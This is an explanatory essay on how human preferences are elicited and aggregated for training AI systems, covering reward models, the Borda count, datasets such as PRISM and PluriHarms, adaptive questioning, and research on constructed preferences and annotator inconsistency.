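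As long as people compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks three or more options by their Borda count, a voting rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues define as an option's average chance of beating the others. This happens because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict the same number of wins for each option as it actually had. In the earlier example with three options, A won 75% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, and the fitted scores predicted 62% and 73%. Both pairs of percentages add up to 135. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

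The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, except where strong feelings make their answers more reliable. That can be an advantage, since a small group with extreme preferences could otherwise outweigh everyone else. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can help by voting against A's closest rival whenever it appears, even when they think the alternative is worse.

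Using average utility is also difficult, because utilities derived from choices can't be compared across people. The "1 unit" and "10 units" in the example are therefore assumptions that no pairwise comparison could confirm.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25% for one trained on both.

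They then trained models that assign each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that people were judging by different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of the range penalises those that score badly by some standard. This reduced the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method detects disagreement without identifying its source, but someone still has to decide that caution is the right response.

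### Later work on mixed populations

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO follows the Borda count as well, and that the result depends on which answers the developers happened to include. In one example with three answers, two equally large groups have different favourites, and the third answer is nobody's favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

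The Borda count can also favour an answer that few people like much. Suppose a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Two thirds of users then prefer medium to long, and two thirds prefer medium to short. Medium therefore wins, even though long and short summaries both have higher average utility. If people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium still wins, but with only 50.3% of the comparisons against either alternative.

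Shirali and colleagues found the same effects in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. Respondents chose one of four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate shift in how often each answer served as the alternative changed the Borda winner. The average utilities are also estimates that depend on an assumed response model, not direct observations.

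If developers know that the same person judged two pairs, they can partly correct DPO's objective, even without knowing who the person is. A full correction is much more demanding. Shirali and colleagues give a method that finds the best average result when every type of user has judged every pair, but it can learn only from pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no direct method can use the other pairs. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type of user, which costs more and requires developers to know which types exist.

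### What preference datasets measure

A dataset can reveal a preference only if the two answers in a pair sometimes differ in the relevant way. If no answer contains a joke, the choices can't show whether people like jokes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use "measurable preferences" for the ways a dataset's paired answers differ, and "expressed preferences" for the differences that predict people's choices.

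They analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair of answers, they converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and took the difference. They trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

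These few features predicted choices fairly well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model scored 0.77. In one dataset, some annotators had written down their reasons, and 60% of those reasons matched at least one of the four features active for the pair being compared, versus 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

How developers generate answers largely determines what they can measure. Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted for four answers with "diverse values", and they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

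Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Jokes and informality helped an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the rejected refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. Anthropic's annotators preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal. Developers often combine such datasets, which makes the source of each comparison another piece of hidden context.

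Even a strong effect in pairwise choices can be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that they lost because sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Opposition to sustainability seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability where it is relevant.

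Annotators also disagreed in ways that the averages didn't show. Answers in paragraphs did much worse overall than answers in bulleted lists, but the researchers estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for each annotator's preference between the two formats slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

Movva and colleagues also used the features to change the data. They reversed the recorded choices in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where people had most clearly chosen a harmful answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on the changed data did so in 46% of cases, with no measurable loss on the test's other tasks. The new labels record what the researchers thought people should have chosen, so the improvement came from overruling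 the preferences the dataset had measured.

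## Adaptive questions and preferences described in words

Some comparisons give a reward model almost no information. If one answer explains how to poach an egg and the other is gibberish, the annotator's choice is predictable. Adaptive methods avoid such comparisons by using earlier answers to choose the next question, as an optician does when choosing which lens to try next. According to Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, choosing comparisons strategically can cut annotation costs by 80%.

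### What a question is worth

Adaptive elicitation repeats a short loop:

1. Hold a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have.
2. For each available question, work out how much the answer would improve the final decision on average.
3. Ask the question with the highest value and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. Stop when no further question is worth its cost, and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

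Suppose a travel agent has to book one of two hotels for a client. She thinks the client is equally likely to be a party-goer, who values hotel A at 10 and hotel B at 4, or a light sleeper, who values A at 0 and B at 6. If she books now, either hotel yields 5 on average. If she first asks which type the client is, and the client always answers correctly, she can book A for a party-goer and B for a light sleeper, which yields (10 + 6)/2 = 8 on average. The question is worth 3, so she should ask it if that outweighs the time and annoyance it causes.

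Now suppose the client answers correctly only 80% of the time.

| The answer points to | Chance of a party-goer | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | She books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party-goer | 0.8 | 8 | 4.4 | A |
| A light sleeper | 0.2 | 2 | 5.6 | B |

Both answers are equally likely, so asking yields (8 + 5.6)/2 = 6.8, and the question is worth 1.8. More generally, a question that the client answers correctly with probability q yields 2 + 6q if q is at least one half.

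An agent who looks only one question ahead may stop too early. Suppose the first answer pointed to a party-goer, and she considers a second question that is just as reliable. If the new answer agrees, she books A. If it disagrees, the two answers cancel out and the hotels are tied again, so she may as well book A. On its own, the second question can't improve her decision. But there is a 32% chance that the answers disagree, and she could then ask a third question, which would be worth 1.8, as the first one was. This option adds 0.32 × 1.8, or about 0.58, so the second question is worth asking if each question costs less than about 0.44.

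The calculation also compares utilities between two possible clients, which no answer from the client can justify. Multiplying the party-goer's values by ten would not change a party-goer's choices. But A would then average 50 and B 23, and the agent would book A whatever the answer to the 80% question, so she would have no reason to ask it.

### Information gain and minimax regret

A company that trains a reward model can't easily calculate how useful a question would be, because it doesn't know which decisions the model will be used for. It can instead ask the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

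For a comparison between two options, let p be the chance that the person picks the first. In simple models, the information in the answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the answer is a toss-up and about 0.01 if it is 99% certain. But the answer may be a toss-up either because the researcher knows too little about the person or because the person can't tell the options apart. Two identical options always give p = 0.5, and asking about them is pointless. The Stanford course therefore also covers a measure that separates the two cases:

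$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid U)$$

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is the researcher's current uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if she knew the person's utility function U. In the hotel example, the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.72 bits, because someone who knew the client's type would still be unsure whether the client would answer correctly. The question therefore yields 0.28 bits of information. For two identical hotels, both terms are 1 bit, so the question yields no information.

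A question can yield many bits and still be useless for the decision. Asking whether the client drinks tea or coffee might yield a full bit, but it wouldn't help the agent choose a hotel.

Adaptive questions save the most effort when only one number is unknown. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many false alarms a doctor would accept to avoid one missed diagnosis. It can show her two diagnostic tests that make these errors at different rates and ask which she prefers. If each pair splits the remaining range in half, ten correct answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Problems with more unknowns take more questions. The Stanford course describes a driving simulator in which the car learned to stay in its lane after 30 comparisons and to avoid collisions after 70.

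These methods need a probability for every possible utility function. Minimax regret, which the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his colleagues have applied to preference elicitation, needs only a set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. An option's regret is how far its utility falls short of the best option's. The recommended option is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest, and further questions are meant to reduce that regret.

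Suppose the travel agent finds a third hotel, C, worth 6 to a party-goer and 3 to a light sleeper.

| Hotel | Regret if a party-goer | Regret if a light sleeper | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Minimax regret picks C, although at even odds C is worth 4.5 on average and the other two hotels are worth 5 each. If the client then gives an answer that only a party-goer would give, the method rules out the light sleeper and recommends A, whose largest possible regret is now 0. In this basic form, the method cannot allow for a mistaken answer, so if the client is really a light sleeper, the regret is 6.

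### When the response model is wrong

The agent estimates a question's value from how reliable she thinks the answers will be, so a mistaken response model affects which questions she asks as well as how she interprets the replies. Suppose she can either phone the client or send a one-click survey. She believes that clients answer correctly 95% of the time in the survey and 80% of the time by phone, so she expects the survey to yield 2 + 6 × 0.95 = 7.7 and the call to yield 6.8. She sends the survey, but clients rush through it and answer correctly only 60% of the time, so it actually yields 2 + 6 × 0.6 = 5.6, less than she expected from the call.

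She also sees no reason to check the survey with a phone call. If the survey points to a party-goer, she thinks it is 95% likely to be right. A contradictory call would lower this only to 83%, and she would still book A, so by her calculation the call is worth nothing. If she had put both questions to every client, she would have noticed how often the answers disagreed.

A response model with one fixed β can cause the same problem if people find some questions harder than others. It overestimates how much the hard questions will reveal, so an adaptive method may select too many of them. Fitting a better response model afterwards can't fully fix this, because the data lack answers to the questions the method would have selected using that model.

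### Interviews by language models

The methods described so far also need a list of options and features in advance. A travel agent who asks only about noise and nightlife may never learn that her client uses a wheelchair. If she asks an open question, the client can mention it.

People also leave things out when they describe their own preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

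In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues' *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model asks questions in ordinary language and infers from the replies what the person wants. The researchers tested the method on content recommendation, moral reasoning and rules for valid email addresses, and found that the replies were often more informative than prompts or labelled examples from users.

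Interpreting a reply in words still requires a response model. To apply Bayes' rule to "I don't mind a bit of noise", the travel agent would need to know how likely a party-goer and a light sleeper each are to say it. Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers rely on a language model to interpret the reply. *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), for example, used one to convert people's descriptions of their job preferences into cardinal utilities. The assumptions behind such a conversion are harder to inspect than a value of β.

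Some researchers combine language models with explicit probabilities. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), a language model selects the relevant features and a Bayesian method chooses what to ask about them. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model sets the starting probabilities for an ordinary choice model, using whatever is known about the user. Until the user makes a choice, those probabilities alone determine what the system does.

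A system's initial guesses can also determine whether it asks anything. If the travel agent starts out 80% sure that her client is a party-goer, a single question with 80% reliability is worth nothing to her, for the same reason the second question was worthless before. A system that starts with a strong guess based on someone's age or job might never ask the question that would have corrected it.

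### The feed-building study

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested interviews on people who wanted to design their own social media feed. People know roughly what they want, such as "funny posts", but they don't foresee decisions like how much sarcasm to allow. The researchers compare their interviewer to a librarian, who treats a reader's first request as provisional and asks what the reader is trying to find out.

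All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two groups. In one group, participants answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it, and what made a post useful or unwelcome. Those in the other group received similar guidance but wrote the new description without an interviewer. The system used the descriptions to filter and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky, so that participants could compare the resulting feeds.

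In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and 23% were neutral. The group also rated more of the interview feed's posts as desired and fewer as undesired. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly, so the improvement probably didn't come just from a second try. The interview helped most when a person's first description had left out more specific or unusual preferences. The researchers found no significant increase in effort or frustration.

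Still, nearly three in ten people preferred the feed they had described without help. The interviewer may also have created some of the preferences it recorded, as a company may when it trains its annotators. Someone who had never thought about sarcasm might decide during the interview that she dislikes it, and then enjoy a feed without it.

### Past choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared words with choices directly. They recruited American adults online and analysed data from 267 of them, after excluding 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were uninformative. (One had written only "select A".)

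Each subject chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on the subject's behalf. Subjects could look back at their own choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute writing. They then made 13 new choices without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents. A randomly selected decision, made either by the subject or by an agent, determined each subject's bonus, so subjects had a financial incentive to write good instructions.

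The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that differed only in what they knew about the subject.

| What the agent received | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by an AI from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. An agent given no information about the subject matched 65%, so the choices added nine points and the instructions added six. A conventional expected-utility model, fitted to the same 13 choices with the Boltzmann choice rule, matched 75%. The language model given those choices was therefore about as accurate as the standard economic method.

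None of these agents could have reached 100%, because people often don't repeat their own risky choices. Someone who repeats every choice 80% of the time, a typical rate in the evidence Chen and Liu cite, gives her usual answer about 89% of the time. Even an agent that knew all her usual answers would therefore match only about 89% of her choices.

Two choices brought the agent up to the level of the written instructions if both came from the harder questions, or both from a set designed to reveal violations of expected utility. Further choices helped less and less. In the easy questions, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout. Most people answer these alike, so p(1 − p) is close to zero and the answers reveal little.

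Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to subjects' difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Their evidence comes from instructions that Claude wrote for each subject, using the subject's 13 choices and the same guidance the subject had received. An agent that followed these instructions did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Subjects more often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude more often used "expected" and "value".

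This shows that text can convey nearly everything an agent could learn from the choices, but not that people could have written such text if they had tried harder. Claude wrote its instructions from the choices alone, so they couldn't contain anything about the subject that the choices didn't. But a subject can write down things that 13 choices don't reveal, such as a plan to take more risks from now on.

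The test also favours choices over written instructions, because an agent's score depends on how well it predicts more choices of the same sort. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payout" because she thinks that is sensible, but then gets nervous and takes the safer lottery. The agent that follows her instructions loses a point, though its choice could equally be the one that reflects what she wanted. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their instructions and choices differ.

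The results also varied widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. The two agents did not differ significantly among subjects who never violated expected utility in the ways the experiment tested, which include the Allais paradox. Each violation was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who violate expected utility have more to explain, because they have to describe how they weigh probabilities as well as how they value money.

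Subjects couldn't tell which agent would serve them better. Before making their new choices, they had to decide whether to give an agent their past choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Most subjects (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't choosing carelessly, but their expectations were often wrong. Participants in the feed study had an easier task, because they could look at both feeds before saying which they preferred.

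### Text profiles and collaborative filtering

Research on recommender systems seems to suggest the opposite. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared predictions based on text descriptions of users' preferences with predictions based on records of the items each user had interacted with. Predictions from text were much better for users with short histories and remained competitive as the histories grew.

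They compared it with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users. One version, matrix factorization, assigns a short list of numbers to every user and every film. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. If the user's numbers are (2, 1) and the film's are (1.5, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The method learns all these numbers from past ratings and uses no information about the films' plots. It therefore can't learn the numbers for a user who hasn't rated anything, a limitation engineers call the cold-start problem.

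A language model learns a great deal about films from its training text, so if a user's profile mentions slow, melancholy science fiction, the model can recommend suitable films without ratings from anyone. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, 2023), examined this advantage by comparing preferences expressed in words with lists of items people had liked.

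The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons:

| | Ellis and Huang | Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Instructions the person wrote in one sitting | A profile of the user's preferences |
| Behaviour | 13 choices by the same person | Interactions between many users and items |
| What predicts from the text | A language model | A text-based predictor |
| What predicts from the behaviour | The same language model | Collaborative filtering |

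The lottery experiment used the same model for both the text and the choices, so any difference in its score came from the information it received. In the recommender study, both the methods and the data differed, so part of the advantage of text may come from information the predictor already had about the items. A language model given the titles of films a user had watched might have the same advantage. Such prior information could help less in the lottery experiment, because the payouts and probabilities fully described each lottery.

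The text in recommender research also isn't always a stated preference. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most researchers have created such profiles by extracting keywords from users' reviews or by having a language model summarise a user's interaction history. A summary of what someone watched is revealed preference rewritten as prose, like the instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices. Even if it predicts well, we learn little about how well people can describe themselves.

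The kind of text matters too. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) asked eight language models to predict a user's rating of a film, book or recipe from five of that user's past ratings. Adding the user's reviews of those five items improved how well the models ranked the ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The reviews helped even when the earlier films had little in common with the new one.

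They also tested general self-descriptions, such as "I like action movies", and found them less useful than the reviews. Models had written these descriptions from the reviews, so the comparison mostly shows how much information a summary loses. In the lottery experiment, a summary lost almost nothing. Attitudes to risk may be easier to summarise than taste in films, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also much more capable than the two small models that wrote the self-descriptions.

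Given reviews, OpenAI's o3 predicted film ratings more accurately than matrix factorization did. But the researchers trained matrix factorization on only the few past ratings per user in their test set, and it normally needs far more. For books and recipes, even the language models given reviews did worse than simply predicting each user's average rating. That baseline was hard to beat because most ratings in those datasets were close to the maximum.

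A company can use both a user's words and their behaviour. Cruz and colleagues got their best predictions by combining text, interaction records and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the text. But the company then needs a rule for when the words and behaviour conflict. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the instructions and the past choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two people with identical instructions and past choices could therefore end up with different lotteries if they used different models.

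## When the question shapes the answer

Many psychologists think people often form a preference while answering a question, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. They call this a constructed preference. Suppose a person's instructions favor one lottery and her past choices favor another. Asking which reflects her real preference assumes she had one before anyone asked. If she didn't, the two elicitation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because each helped create the preference it recorded.

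### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The P bet almost always wins, while the $ bet has the larger prize. In the first experiment, which used only imaginary money, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one.

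The students chose the P bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83% of students never showed it. The students who reversed rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so they weren't simply indifferent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and that she sometimes reports the opposite of her true preference, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Sort the answers into four shares:

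- a: she chooses the P bet and prices it higher
- b: she chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher
- c: she chooses the $ bet but prices the P bet higher
- d: she chooses the $ bet and prices it higher

As long as both kinds of answer are more reliable than a coin toss, the two error rates cancel out and leave

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}$$

In the first experiment the shares were 8.5%, 42.5%, 3.1% and 45.9%, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no such pair of error rates fits the answers.

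Their explanation is that people pay attention to different things in the two tasks. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough, so they overprice the $ bet. A choice has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supports this. The relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also concluded that payoffs carry more weight in pricing than in choice.

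In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and sold their bets through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. They went through every choice and price three times and could revise their earlier answers. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and five sometimes did.

The researchers then tried to talk 11 of them out of it. As a last resort, they described a money pump like the stamp collector's, in which the student would buy the $ bet at her own high price, swap it for the P bet and sell that back at her own lower price. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt. One student said he valued the $ bet differently when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

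In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who had more betting experience than most students.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that any of this mattered for economics. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They offered real incentives and varied the method, but the reversals persisted. By their measure, incentives made reversals more common, although later researchers have disputed that comparison. Money gives people a reason to think harder about a bet, but they still have to decide how much weight to give the prize.

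### Answers from people with no opinion

People also answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that the correlation was low on several issues, as if many respondents had answered at random. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

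Repeating a question doesn't easily separate people with no view from people with a weak one. Suppose 20% of people have a firm view and each of the other 80% picks one of two answers at random every time. Then 60% of people will give the same answer twice. But 60% will also do so if everyone has a view and reports it correctly about 72% of the time. A third round doesn't help, because 40% will give the same answer all three times in either case. The two populations first differ in the fourth round, when 30% of the first and 28% of the second will have given the same answer every time. Yet the survey measures everyone's views in the second population and only a fifth of people's in the first.

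### Inconsistent scores in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF has the same problem. They studied two datasets in which people score text on a scale of about 100 points. One is PRISM, where participants rate chatbots' answers. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people judged how harmful it would be to make each of 150 requests to an AI system.

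An annotator counted as inconsistent if she gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

These percentages are hard to interpret. In more than half of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two chatbot answers were not identical, so the annotator may have had a good reason to score them differently. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a pair: an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports 43,933 pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differ in ways that ought to affect the score. By the criteria in another appendix, annotators correctly gave the worse request a clearly higher score in roughly 100 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

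The researchers also narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which someone had scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
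| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The first two types are based on the idea that nobody has much reason to care about a greeting, and that a neutral answer about a controversial person can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator has in mind.

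The researchers chose the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. They also relied on their own judgment to sort them, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each kind of content. They decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks, and classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They then treated the strong link between content and type as evidence for their scheme, although they had used the content to decide the type. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

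Even the greeting has other possible explanations. As *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records, participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing a number, so they couldn't deliberately repeat an earlier score. *PRISM-X* (2026) adds that a conversation opened with answers from up to four models, and only the highest-rated model continued. A low score might therefore mean that the participant preferred to talk to one of the other models. The score would still be informative, but as a comparison with whatever else was on the screen.

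### The same request in other words

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same information in different words. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they judged to be equivalent.

| Request | Average harm score for each wording | Annotators whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
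|---|---|---|
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 5% |

One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to the reactor request about "ignoring alarms" and 0 to the one about suppressing "automatic shutdown mechanisms". The average rating also fell by 15 points, so the second wording seemed less harmful to people in general.

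For the app requests, nearly as many annotators changed their scores by a lot, but they moved about as far up as down, so the average barely changed. Their judgments were unstable, but there is little sign that either wording pushed them in a particular direction. The difference matters to a company because averaging over many annotators removes this instability but not a consistent shift caused by the wording.

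On the harmless question about executives, 89% of annotators gave scores within 15 points of each other, which supports the reply that people are consistent when the answer is easy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one chatbot answer is clearly better than another. How much of a dataset is unreliable therefore depends on how many of its comparisons are easy. PluriHarms isn't typical, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

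Random clicking doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent scores, since it would have made scores on the executives question inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But people may read easy questions carefully and lose patience with hard ones, and the researchers themselves blame inattention for the score of 47 that one annotator gave an answer that only repeated the prompt.

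### When inconsistent annotators are removed

*Position* reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. For each annotator, the researchers measured how much her scores varied across all the requests on one theme, such as harm to children, and divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of her scores. A low ratio counts as consistent.

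This ratio doesn't compare two answers to the same question. An annotator who scores every request about children 95 and every request about finance 10 gets a perfect result, while one who separates innocent questions about children from dangerous ones may look inconsistent. The researchers found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and they infer that inconsistency makes people too permissive. Some people may instead just score by topic and treat everything on an alarming topic as harmful.

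The 18.6% seems to combine two results. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Only the total, 28, comes close to 18.6%. Removing the less consistent annotators alone flips about 11% of verdicts. That is still a substantial share for a step a company might regard as routine data cleaning, though verdicts on borderline requests are also the most likely to flip when the panel changes slightly.

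### Richer models of noise

Many machine learning researchers would respond to all this by building a better response model, which could account for each annotator's reliability and each question's difficulty. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the model can record a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this interpretation is often right, but they object that the 75% may also come from someone with no preference, or from a feature of the wording that a chatbot shouldn't learn from.

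A model can also include a term for the wording, but that term can be estimated only if the dataset contains the same question in different words. If every annotator saw only the first reactor request, no model could estimate how much the phrase "ignoring alarms" contributed to the average of 80. Supporters of richer models are right that existing methods can describe these effects. But to use those methods, a company has to change what it asks, and in most preference datasets no one sees the same item twice.

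### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their answer. The experiment draws on research on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph, and mostly did not notice the swap.

Fifty online participants each saw 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

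Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" that linked the name to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

"Unreported" is more exact than "unnoticed". In a questionnaire afterwards, nine participants described the swaps although they hadn't objected to any at the time. The reasons people wrote are also revealing:

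| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either answer | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this coding, with manual checks. If the coding is right, participants were more likely to defend their original choice without realising it than to invent reasons for the option they had not chosen.

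People who miss a swap either don't firmly remember what they chose or trust the page more than their memory, but their original choice may not have been arbitrary. Someone might pick the quieter of two hotels for a good reason, fail to notice a week later that her booking names the other one, and still pick the quiet one if she saw both descriptions again. Wu didn't ask participants to choose again, so we can't tell how many would have made the same choice. The page also showed one answer at a time, so participants couldn't compare answers, and RLHF work doesn't usually require written reasons.

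The swaps do cast doubt on people's explanations. If a fifth of the reasons fit an answer the person had rejected, a company should be careful about treating annotators' written reasons as a record of why they chose. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swap later chose in line with it. Believing they had made a choice seems to have changed what they preferred, which is better evidence that preferences are constructed than the failure to notice a swap.

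### Language models as judges

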